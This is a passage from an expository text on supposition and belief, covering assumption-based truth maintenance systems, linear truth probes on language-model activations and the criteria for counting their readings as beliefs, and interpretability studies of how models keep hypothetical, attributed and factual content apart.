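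Supposition is also something a reasoner does at a particular time. Anyone with the credences in the barometer table has a conditional credence of 0.69 in a storm given a low reading, even while asleep and even if they have never supposed that the barometer was low. Conditional credence is therefore best seen as a standard for the results of indicative supposition with a premise that might be true. A system can meet this standard by dividing credences, searching a working copy, or looking up a stored answer. For premises it knows to be impossible, it needs rules of inference and a record of which conclusions depend on the premise.

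### Keeping track of assumptions with labels

Programs that keep such records, called truth maintenance systems, have existed for decades. They work alongside a problem solver, the part of the program that draws the inferences. Early ones, such as Jon Doyle's, marked every claim as "in" (currently believed) or "out" and required the "in" claims to be consistent. They could therefore explore only one set of assumptions at a time. To try another, they had to work out again which claims were in.

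*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) removed this restriction by labelling each claim with the assumptions it rests on. Whenever the problem solver draws an inference, it gives the system a *justification*, which lists the claims it used and the claim it derived. From these justifications, the system computes each claim's label, which contains every minimal set of assumptions that is enough to derive the claim, meaning that no assumption in the set can be dropped. A claim with two independent derivations has two sets in its label. If a claim needs no assumptions, its label contains only the empty set, and the claim holds whatever is assumed.

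Suppose the planner is considering two assumptions: A, that the bridge was closed all day, and C, that van 3's position report is accurate. The report places the van on the bridge at noon, and a closed bridge has barriers across it. The problem solver draws three conclusions.

| Line | Conclusion | Derived from | Label at first | Label after the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No van was on the bridge at noon | A | {A} | {A} |
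| 2 | Van 3 was on the bridge at noon | C | {C} | {C} |
| 3 | Van 3 got past the barriers | A and C | {A, C} | none |

The problem solver then reports that lines 1 and 2 can't both be true. The system combines their labels and records the set {A, C} as a "nogood", meaning that no consistent set of assumptions can include both. Line 3 loses its label because it depended on that combination. Lines 1 and 2 are unaffected, and the planner can go on reasoning from either assumption. In classical logic, anything can be derived from a contradiction, and in Doyle's system the program would have had to give up A or C before going on. De Kleer gives an abstract example with the same structure as this one.

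Several of the operations that began this section can be done with labels. The system opens a context by choosing a set of assumptions, and a claim belongs to that context if at least one set in the claim's label is included in the chosen set. Discharge takes no extra work because a claim labelled {A} amounts to the conditional "if A, then this", and de Kleer reads labels as implications. The design resembles Langland-Hassan's picture, in which every result carries its "if" clause and nothing needs quarantining. But it also has the shared inference machinery that Nichols and Stich propose, because the problem solver applies the same rules to every claim regardless of its label. At least for machines, the choice between a separate workspace and conditional beliefs looks more like a choice of data structure than a disagreement about what supposition is.

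The system handles impossible premises like any others, without using probabilities. If R is the assumption that the square root of 2 is a fraction a/b in lowest terms, then "a is even", "b is even" and the resulting contradiction all get the label {R}. The system then records {R} as a nogood, and every line that depended only on R loses its label. The basic system doesn't handle negation, so the problem solver itself has to conclude that R is false.

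A label can become very long, because n assumptions form 2ⁿ possible sets and a claim may be derivable from many of them. De Kleer recommends the method for problems that require comparing many solutions, and says that older systems are better suited to finding just one.

The labels also don't show which assumptions the program believes. An assumption in de Kleer's sense can be something the planner relies on every day, such as that its map is up to date, or something a dispatcher asked it to consider briefly. Claims that depend on either get the same kind of label. Whether an assumption is a belief or a supposition depends on which set of assumptions the planner uses to direct the vans. If the dispatcher's premise got into that set by mistake, the planner would send the vans through the tunnel even though every label was still correct.

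## Truth probes and the criteria for finding beliefs in a language model

De Kleer's program keeps its assumptions in explicit sets, so an engineer can look up which set it is using to direct the vans. A language model has no such sets, so researchers have to infer from its activations which statements it takes to be true. They usually use a truth probe, which is trained to tell true statements from false ones. If a simple probe succeeds on many kinds of statement, the model must be computing something that correlates with truth, but it is harder to show that this is a belief.

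### How researchers build a truth probe

The usual recipe starts with statements whose truth nobody disputes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences about cities, half of them true, such as "The city of Paris is in France." They fed these to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model with 32 layers, and recorded the residual stream at the full stop, the only token that can take in information from the whole sentence. At each layer, the recording is a vector h of 4,096 numbers. Poulis and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the training sentences, μ, and trained a probe of the form

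p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w is a list of 4,096 weights, one for each number in the vector. The probe multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products, and σ converts the sum into a value between 0 and 1. If the vectors had only two numbers, with w = (2, −1) and h − μ = (1, 0.5), the sum would be 1.5 and p would be about 0.82. Training adjusts the weights so that p rises for statements labelled true and falls for statements labelled false. Training the probe does not change the language model, and the probe has no access to the words. The trained w is the truth direction, and p is higher the further an activation lies along it.

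The experimenters then test the probe on sentences they held back, and on other topics and sentence forms. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one scores 0.

Researchers also have to choose which layer to probe. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) picked the layer where the representations of true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group, which was layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues instead trained a separate probe at every layer, because the best layer depends on the task. Probes for simple facts scored almost perfectly in the early to middle layers, while probes for sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" did well only in much later layers.

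A probe with thousands of weights might create a pattern that the model doesn't have. To check this, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained four kinds of probe on statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, whereas all four scored 1.0 on the real model. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training, although it could still reflect something that only correlates with truth.

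### The early probes and the word "not"

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built one of the first truth probes in 2023, using a small neural network instead of a single direction. They collected 6,084 statements on six topics, trained the probe on five and tested it on the sixth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and got accuracies between 69 and 97 percent, depending on the topic and layer.

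But almost none of the statements contained a negation. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore wrote new ones that did, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes again. The table shows the percentage of statements that the probes classified correctly. About half of the statements were true, so guessing would get about 50% right.

| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
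|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Negated facts | Other topics | 37 | 37 | 41 |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negations about companies | 60 | 57 | 53 |
| Companies | Other topics | 74 | 77 | 72 |
| Negated companies | Other topics | 43 | 46 | 56 |
| Negated companies | All topics, plus negations of facts | 60 | 63 | 57 |

The results after the wider training are the strongest evidence against the probes. Those probes had trained on the affirmative version of every test statement and on many other negations, yet they did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably learned to detect a feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not in other sentences.

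Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search or CCS. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation, and trains a probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

where p⁺ is the probe's output for the statement and p⁻ its output for the negation. The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. The second keeps the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. In the original experiments, accuracy was often above 80 percent, and slightly higher than that of the models' own answers. But it was only 62.1 percent on GPT-J, the one model tested that, like today's chatbots, simply predicts each token from the ones before it.

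On LLaMA 30b, Levinstein and Herrmann's CCS probes almost eliminated the penalty but were right only 50 to 57 percent of the time. At layer 56 the average output was 0.990 for affirmative sentences and 0.012 for negated ones, so the probe was detecting the word "not". Detecting "not" satisfies the formula perfectly, since each pair contains one sentence with the word and one without. Burns and colleagues had foreseen this and rescaled the activations to hide the grammatical difference, but the rescaling did not work in these experiments. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, by Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, applies a later variant of the method to harmful and safe statements. This variant directly measures how consistent a model's representations remain when a statement is reversed.

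### Why coherence cannot pick out belief

A better rescaling might have fixed those probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that the approach would still fail because many properties other than truth are also coherent. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, is 1. The same holds for "true and easy to verify online", or for truth combined with any other property.

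This sum doesn't quite prove the point, because CCS compares a statement with its negation. On an obscure question, most people believe neither, so a probe for "true and commonly believed" would give both statements low scores and incur a penalty. But the researchers' test sets consist of well-known facts, so exactly one statement in each pair is both true and commonly believed, and the probe would incur no penalty.

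The follow-up paper *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives a cleaner example, which is truth in some other possible world. One such world is like ours except that the bridge is closed, with every consequence worked out. In that world, exactly one of each statement and its negation is true, a conjunction is true whenever both its parts are, and the other rules of logic hold. A representation of what is true there would therefore pass any test of coherence, however many sentences the experimenter used. The route planner's working copy of its map is a small example of such a representation, and it contains a supposition.

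### Were the probes at fault, or the models?

Bao and colleagues dispute the explanation given for why probes fail on negated statements. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, using six topics and eight Llama models. The probes failed on every topic for the weakest models, both versions of Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four topics for the 13-billion-parameter models and the newer 8-billion-parameter ones, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for its instruction-tuned version. For the stronger models, the type of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues infer that the failures came from inconsistency in the weaker models, and that simple probes are good enough when a model represents truth consistently.

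The trend supports their account, although they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold because 0.5 is chance level. Their account also fits Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from an early model.

A probe's accuracy also depends on the layer it is trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, these probes were nearly perfect on other affirmative sentences, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0. They scored "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, probably because those layers represent the mismatch between Paris and Australia but haven't yet combined it with "not". In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both forms.

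Poulis and colleagues traced the change by measuring how much of the truth-related variation in the activations lay along two directions. The general direction separates true from false statements whether or not they contain a negation, while the other reverses for negated statements. At layer 7 the reversing direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variation and the general one for about 0.10. At layer 12 each accounted for about 0.33, and after that the general direction accounted for more. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a probe by Lennart Bürger and colleagues that reached 94 percent accuracy at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, and infers that models determine truth in their early to middle layers. Poulis and colleagues' measurements suggest that models have only partly done so by this depth. Bao and colleagues also probed the 8-billion-parameter models at about this depth,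 so a deeper layer might have given better results. But Levinstein and Herrmann used the last layers of their model, so an early layer can't explain their failures.

### The four criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for counting what a probe finds as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each requirement is a matter of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets them. They look inside the model because its behaviour seemed to offer too little evidence, since a model has no clear preferences and can't collect on a bet. That reason is weaker now that researchers gather thousands of choices from models, but a probe can still be useful when a model's choices and statements might both be misleading.

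**Accuracy** means that what the probe reads from the model is mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. The argument for this criterion is that beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do that best. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the criterion with the principle of charity as Davidson used it. Someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that the speaker is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.

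False beliefs may be excluded by definition, and training a probe on correct labels increases that risk. If a model has absorbed a common error, a probe that faithfully reported the model's view would get that statement wrong, and training would push the probe away from reporting that view. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a forecaster who relies entirely on an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing everything the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's opinions. The labels can also be wrong. One statement in Azaria and Mitchell's data says that humans have five senses, which is debatable, and a probe for what people commonly believe might do better on it than a probe for truth.

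Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones. A model trained on deceptive text could then have beliefs that were reasonable but false. The two chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. They apply it only to suitable questions and aim to use the probe later to find false beliefs. This order is sensible, but it assumes that a false belief looks the same inside the model as a true one. To check that assumption, researchers need cases with independent evidence that the model believes something false.

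**Coherence** requires the probe's readings to be roughly consistent or, if they are degrees of belief, to roughly obey the probability axioms. Sentences with the same meaning should also get the same reading. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" describe the same situation, so a large difference between their scores would leave it unclear what the model believes. The method must also work on logical combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, for example, but a coherent system won't be confident of both. However, coherence doesn't single out beliefs, and CCS failed because too many other properties a probe could detect are also coherent.

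**Uniformity** requires that a single probe work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. The benefit is clearest when researchers don't already know the answers. If a model interviews job applicants and recommends one, the employer would want to check whether the recommendation reflects the model's beliefs about the applicants. That is possible only with a probe that carries over from questions with known answers.

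A model could track truth piecemeal and still have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, meant to make the representation useful to investigators. What counts as uniform also depends on the tools available. If researchers knew in advance that a model evaluates complex sentences in later layers, they could look in different layers for different sentences and their method could still be uniform.

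The evidence is mixed for the simplest method, which uses one direction at one layer. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on one-step arithmetic at layer 25 carried over well to simple facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. But a probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain information about them. Putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also changed the truth direction, making it almost perpendicular to the one for the bare statement. These models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more uniform.

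**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation, in a role appropriate for a belief, when it produces text. A probe alone can't show this, so researchers also change the model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, then altered the activations that seemed to encode its truth and checked whether the answer changed. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, in which a customer who wants to save money asks a model whether to buy a $50 record player or a $75 one. If an experimenter pushes the model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model should recommend the $75 one and say that it is cheaper.

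This criterion is hard to apply because nobody knows the model's overall procedure for turning beliefs into text. True beliefs help both an honest speaker and a liar, but the two say different things, so an investigator who doesn't know the model's aims can't always predict how changing a belief should affect its output. Interventions can also fail to have the predicted effect. In *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025), researchers could read a "belief axis" from a model's activations, but steering the model along it left the final solutions unchanged.

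### Testing all four together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all the criteria in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each selects information from earlier tokens in its own way, so probing single heads locates a signal more precisely.

Large models were strongly sensitive to truth, which satisfies the accuracy criterion. Steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' later behaviour, which supports the use criterion. Training on varied data produced truth directions that held across domains, as uniformity requires. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, and found it only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. They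 conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism.

This is the best available answer to the objection that truth probes find information that the model never uses. The evidence that the model uses the information matters most, because the early probes came without any. But steering a model along almost any prominent direction will change what it writes, so a change in behaviour supports belief only if it is the change that a different belief would produce, as in the record player example.

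Probes trained on one task often fail on others, and Junteng Liu and colleagues got better transfer by training on more than 40 datasets. With thousands of dimensions, however, a probe trained on many subjects might combine several separate signals, such as one for geography and another for arithmetic, into one direction that works for all of them. Success on a subject absent from the training data is better evidence of uniformity, meaning that the model has a single representation of truth.

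The moderate coherence score fits the finding in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) that the probabilities from its probes were seldom exactly coherent, but most needed only modest adjustments to become so. People aren't exactly coherent either, so this is not a serious failing.

### What a high probe score could mean

If a probe gives "The bridge is closed" a score of 0.97, the model might represent the sentence as true. The score might instead reflect the model's credence in the sentence, how plausible the sentence is as text, or whether people would generally endorse it.

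Plausibility is a serious alternative explanation for what truth probes detect, because language models are trained largely to predict text, and on ordinary topics true sentences are more common than false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track likelihood or coherence instead of belief. Researchers can test for this with true sentences that people rarely write and false ones that they often repeat. The negation experiments were partly such a test, and the later probes that passed it are harder to explain by word associations alone.

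Social endorsement is harder to rule out, because researchers can label only settled claims, and most people endorse those. Levinstein and Herrmann's list of possible confusions includes "true and socially acceptable to assert" and "accepted by the scientific community". The role-play study found some reassuring evidence about a related signal, which is what people believed in the past. It trained a second probe to separate statements that people of a past era believed from statements that were false even by that era's standards. This probe's direction was nearly at right angles to the truth direction, so past belief and truth are largely separate signals in those models.

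A probe's output looks like the model's credence but comes from the probe's own training. CCS, for example, gives outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation a penalty of 0.16, but gives 0.99 and 0.01 a penalty of only 0.0001, so training pushes the outputs towards 0 and 1 however unsure the model is. Supervised probes can be well calibrated, but to the labels rather than to the model's confidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* therefore treats its probabilities as estimates of how strongly the model's representations support a claim, and does not take them to reveal one underlying set of credences.

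### Which attitude do the criteria detect?

Accuracy doesn't distinguish belief from high credence. A system that believes the answers to questions such as whether Paris is in France and one that gives those answers a probability of 0.99 are right equally often. Uniformity doesn't distinguish them either, since a system could use one format for its credences on every subject.

Coherence could help distinguish belief from high credence if the test used long conjunctions, as the preface paradox suggests. A model's internal state would behave like a credence if it weakened as the experimenter added independent claims, about as fast as their joint probability falls. The state should stay strong if the model took each claim as settled. Bao and colleagues found that their probes carried over to conjunctions, but these joined only two well-known facts. With a credence of 0.99 in each, the pair still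 has a probability of about 0.98, which is practically the same result as belief would give.

Use is the most promising criterion for distinguishing belief from high credence, because the two differ in whether the system still allows for error. To detect this difference, the experimenter needs a decision in which even a small chance of error should matter. Asking "true or false?" before and after an intervention can't reveal it, since lowering a credence from 0.99 to 0.01 would also reverse the answer.

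Distinguishing belief from supposition requires different tests. Coherence can't separate them, as the example of another possible world shows. Accuracy helps a little. If a model reads thousands of bare statements and marks the true ones, it is not just supposing whatever it reads, because then it would mark the false ones too. But this doesn't show what the same direction does when the text includes "Suppose that Paris is in Italy". Poulis and colleagues cite work by Stefan Schouten and colleagues in which placing a premise before a statement shifted the probe's output for that statement. The model may have come to believe the premise, or the direction may mark what holds in the current context, whether as fact or as supposition.

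Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity criterion covers different subjects but not different contexts, so a truth direction could satisfy it fully and still respond the same way to claims the model supposes and claims it believes. Their use criterion can distinguish belief from supposition if the experimenter tests what the model asserts and does outside the hypothetical question, because the model can draw inferences from both.

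Stability over time would bear most directly on the difference, but it isn't one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. They discuss it but leave it out because philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should relate across time, and because researchers had not yet developed good ways to measure this with probes. Within a single conversation, however, an experimenter can introduce a premise, withdraw it, and check whether the activations still mark its consequences as true.

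## How language models keep hypothetical and attributed content apart from fact

A text can say that someone believes a cup is blue when it is actually red, and a language model that reads the text has to keep the two colours apart. The model has no working copy like the route planner's, so it must separate them another way. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) investigates how, using items such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

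The model then completes either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". A capable model continues the first with "blue" and the second with "red". Steele and colleagues worked mainly with open-weight models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Versions not trained to follow instructions needed a few worked examples first. Without them, they tended to repeat the last colour mentioned.

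The researchers conclude that the model uses two components. A *value slot* holds a colour, and a *router*, at the last token of the question, selects whether the model reads out the colour attributed to Anna or the real one.

### Finding the slot and the router

The evidence comes from swapping activations between texts. Suppose the model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue, and in a separate run that she believes it is red. If the experimenters copy the right part of the second run's activations into the first, the answer changes from "blue" to "red". Copying everything would show very little, so they need to find a small part that is enough. They used *distributed alignment search*, a method that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, which looks for a few directions in activation space. If h is an activation in the first run and d the matching activation in the second, the swap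 produces

h′ = h + RRᵀ(d − h),

where the columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The swap replaces whatever h has along those directions with what d has, and leaves the rest of h alone. For example, if activations had only two numbers, with h = (3, 1) and d = (−3, 5), and the search had picked the first axis, h′ would be (−3, 1). The software adjusts R until the swap makes the second text's colour as likely an answer as possible. The model's weights stay fixed, and the experimenters test R on items that they didn't use to find it.

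Denis Sutter and colleagues have warned that in a search like this, a researcher can match any network to any algorithm if the mappings are flexible enough. Steele and colleagues therefore allowed only straight directions, usually eight out of thousands, and compared each result with a swap along random directions.

The first search found directions at the colour word that controlled what the model said about Anna's belief. The experimenters then used the same directions on questions about the real colour, where they should have had little effect if they marked a colour as believed. According to Steele and colleagues, the directions had 89 to 95 percent of their usual effect, although the average for OLMo was 87 percent. The result also held when the texts described materials instead of colours. The directions therefore encode which colour or material it is, not whether it is believed or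 real. Both colours have to be available at once, so each presumably stays at its own word in a shared format, rather than in the single container that the word "slot" suggests.

The colour words do carry some information about whether a colour is believed or real. A probe on one Qwen model distinguished the two perfectly, even though the slot directions that set the answer didn't separate them. The router might use this information to find the right word, but the swaps didn't test that.

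To find the router, the experimenters used a text about a different object in a third colour, such as one where Ben believes that a bowl is green. They copied a few directions from its last token into a question about the cup that the model would normally answer with "red". The answer changed to "blue", Anna's colour, in every case. It would have been "green" if the copied directions had carried a colour. Copying from a text about a real colour changed "blue" to "red" just as reliably.

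The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. When the experimenters used the wrong router in place of the right one, it had at most 16 percent of the right router's effect in the main tests and at most 28 percent in any test. Both figures are below the 30 percent limit they had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. The highest figures came from Qwen, while on Mistral and OLMo the wrong router had 1 percent or less of the right router's effect.

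A swap can also push a model into a state it would never reach by itself. So to check that the model normally uses the routers, the experimenters removed the router directions from ordinary runs on a single text.

| Model | Question about | Correct normally | Correct without the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Anna's belief | 95.6% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Anna's belief | 60% | 0% |
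| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

When the right router was removed, the model tended to give the other colour. Removing the wrong router or eight random directions made almost no difference. This is the best evidence in the study, and it also helps address a failed control. Copying a belief router into a question already about belief should change nothing, but on Qwen it spoiled some answers. Steele and colleagues attribute this to slightly unnatural activations produced by the swap, which the removal test doesn't use.

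### How the model retrieves a value

Once the model has selected Anna's view, it still has to fetch the colour from earlier in the text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced a similar process in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, mainly in Llama-3-70B. In a typical story, Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes is in the cup, the model

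1. marks each character, object and drink by its order of mention, so that Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second of their kind;
2. copies the markers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", next to that word's own marker, "second drink";
3. copies the markers for Carla and the cup from the question to the last token;
4. uses attention to match the two sets of copies, which brings the marker "second drink" to the last token;
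5. uses that marker to find the word "coffee" and gives it as the answer.

Steps 4 and 5 are both *lookbacks*. In each, a copy of some marker at the last token acts as a pointer, and a matching copy at an earlier word acts as an address. Attention then retrieves whatever is stored beside the address. This design suits a model that reads from left to right, because the drinks appear before the question. The model labels them as it reads and retrieves one when a question requires it.

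In the most telling experiment, Prakash and colleagues used a second story that reversed the order of the characters and objects and had new drinks, so that the right answer was now the first drink, tea. They copied the last token's activation from this story into the model's run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activation already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, which it would not have given for either story alone. At that stage, the activation must have contained something like "first drink" but not yet a drink's name.

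Each container in these stories is filled only once, so a character is either right about its contents or doesn't know them. The lookbacks explain how the model connects Carla with her coffee, but the same steps could also answer a question about what she poured. Steele and colleagues provide the evidence on beliefs that conflict with the facts. In some of their texts, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna do it, so the model has to infer that Carol thinks the cup is blue. When they changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer changed in about 99 percent of cases. In models without instruction training, slot directions found for stated beliefs had 74 to 97 percent of their usual effect on these inferred beliefs, and the same was true of directions found for inferred beliefs and applied to stated ones. However, only about three of the eight directions in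 each set were even roughly aligned with the other set. The router may be part of the pointer in a lookback, but Steele and colleagues say the attention step still needs a direct test.

### Beliefs, paintings and hypotheticals

In the companion study *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) asked whether models handle suppositions and other departures from fact in the same way as attributed beliefs. They used three smaller models, Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, and nine kinds of context, including paintings, dreams, films, the past, reported speech, beliefs and hypotheticals. In a typical text, a cup is blue in reality but would be green "if things were different". Probes could read both colours from the activations when the text mentioned the cup again.

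For the swaps, the experimenters trained a set of directions on one kind of context and applied it to others. They reported the results as a transfer index,

(effect on other contexts − random effect) / (effect on the original context − random effect),

which is 0 if the trained directions do no better than random ones and 1 if they work as well on other contexts as on their own. Subtracting the random effect matters here. On Qwen, trained directions changed 81 to 85 percent of answers in other contexts, but random ones already changed about a third. The index averaged 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, so Qwen and Falcon3 only just passed, and some individual runs fell short. Directions trained on paintings transferred least well.

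In the models' activations, beliefs were no further from hypotheticals than from other kinds of context, although philosophers of language usually treat belief reports as a special case. Larger models handled nested contexts in a similar way. For "Alice used to believe the cup was blue", they reused the slot for what she believes now but had a separate router. Possibility was the exception, as models often gave the actual colour when a text said that someone *might* believe the cup was blue.

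The model seems to retrieve the hypothetical colour from the original sentence each time it needs it, rather than keep it in a dedicated store like the workspace that Nichols and Stich proposed for human pretence. In texts with two objects, a probe at the mention of one object could barely distinguish that object's colours from the other's, and even this slight ability disappeared after about 16 sentences of filler.

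Supposing also involves drawing conclusions, so the companion study gave models a rule (blue and green things go to Anna, red and brown things go to Ben) and asked either for an object's colour or for who gets it. On Qwen, directions trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the model's conclusion about who gets the object. Directions trained to change the recipient also succeeded every time, and they changed the reported colour in 32 percent of cases.

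The separation was less clean on Falcon3, where the directions for the reported colour also changed the recipient in 49 percent of cases. Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all. The second set of directions may also encode the recipient the model has already computed. If so, the experiment separates a premise from a conclusion rather than two versions of one premise. Either way, an investigator who changes a model's stated premise can't assume that its conclusions will change too. This experiment used a single rule and texts with only one context, so it doesn't show how models reason inside a hypothetical.

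Two of the operations in the planner's what-if calculation now have good support, at least in short, artificial texts. The model keeps a supposed value available without overwriting the actual one, and it reads out the value needed to answer the question. But "actual" here means only what the text presents as real. The cup is invented, and the model's only source for its actual colour is the sentence that begins "In reality". Because the text supplies both colours, the router could work perfectly in a model that believed neither. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether anything they found is a belief. To involve the model's own view, an experimenter has to use a subject on which the model already has one.

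### Premises that contradict what a model knows

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) give the example of asking which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model has to set aside its knowledge that Paris is in France while still using its knowledge that the tower is in Paris. This combination of override and selective retrieval resembles the adjustment the planner makes to its working copy.

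In the main tests, models had to judge whether one event causes another, assuming a given premise. Guessing would get half the answers right. GPT-4o and GPT-5 (in its reasoning mode) scored between 90 and 100 percent when the premise agreed with common knowledge. They scored between 60 and 75 percent when it added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy called Timmy eat vegetables, and about 50 percent when it contradicted common knowledge. Training GPT-4o on 160 examples helped a great deal with new information but only slightly with contradictions.

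Some of these questions are unclear, however. In one, the model must assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand and decide whether heavy rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, since deserts have cacti. But a careful reader could still believe that too much rain kills a cactus, which the premise doesn't rule out. A score near 50 percent may therefore partly reflect disagreement about which other beliefs should change with the premise. Logic problems avoid this difficulty because the answer follows from the stated premises alone. On those, *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) found a smaller drop, from an average of 72 percent across eleven models when the content agreed with their knowledge to 58 percent when it didn't.

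To study the cause, Yamin and colleagues trained small transformers on invented facts of the form "A is related to B" until the models could combine two facts that they had never seen together. They then trained the models further on questions with a premise that changed one fact. The models first learned to repeat whatever name appeared in the premise, a shortcut that gives the right answer when the premise changes the second fact in the chain, as in the Eiffel Tower question. Later in training they did worse on those questions. They never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although a third of the training questions had irrelevant premises, and their main difficulty was recognising when a premise mattered.

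Further training did not itself cause the failure, because the same models easily learned to write out their intermediate steps that way. When Yamin and colleagues instead mixed the what-if questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100 percent on all types, and it rose faster if a special token explicitly marked those questions as counterfactual. Consistent with this, *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes the failures of large models to their training data, which cover mainly factual versions of questions. Yamin and colleagues add that companies train commercial models to stick to known facts, which could explain why those models tend to ignore a false premise while the small ones relied on it too much.

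Transformers can reason counterfactually when they have no stored fact to override. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers on sequences of numbers that follow the rule y = βx + u, where u is a disturbance specific to each observation. Suppose β is 2 and the model is given x = 3 with y = 7. To predict what y would have been if x had been 5, it has to infer that u was 1, keep that value, and calculate 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. The transformers learned to predict such values accurately, but versions without attention failed. The architecture can carry out the calculation, so the difficulty with Paris seems to come from the competing knowledge in the weights.

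Newer models keep contexts apart very well when the text contains everything they need. In the companion study by Steele and colleagues, GPT-4.1 and other large models tracked the real and painted colours of eight objects without mixing any up. They still got 90 to 100 percent right when they had to work out the painted colours from a rule, whereas Llama-8B got 31 percent.

Open-ended questions remain harder. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 220 of them, including what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Another model, GPT-5.4, scored each answer for sound causal steps and for coverage of what a good explanation needs. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. Only 14.5 percent of GPT-5.5's weak answers drifted from the premise, compared with 30 to 39 percent for the other models. Missing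 or unsupported causal steps were the most common fault for every model and affected about half of GPT-5.5's weak answers. GPT-5.5 therefore had less trouble keeping to a false premise than working out what follows from it. Both leading models already have successors, and scores on such broad questions reflect thoroughness as much as skill at supposing.

### What happens to the premise afterwards

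The swap experiments end when the model names a colour, so they provide no evidence about discharge. The nearest evidence comes from studies that withdraw or correct something the model has read.

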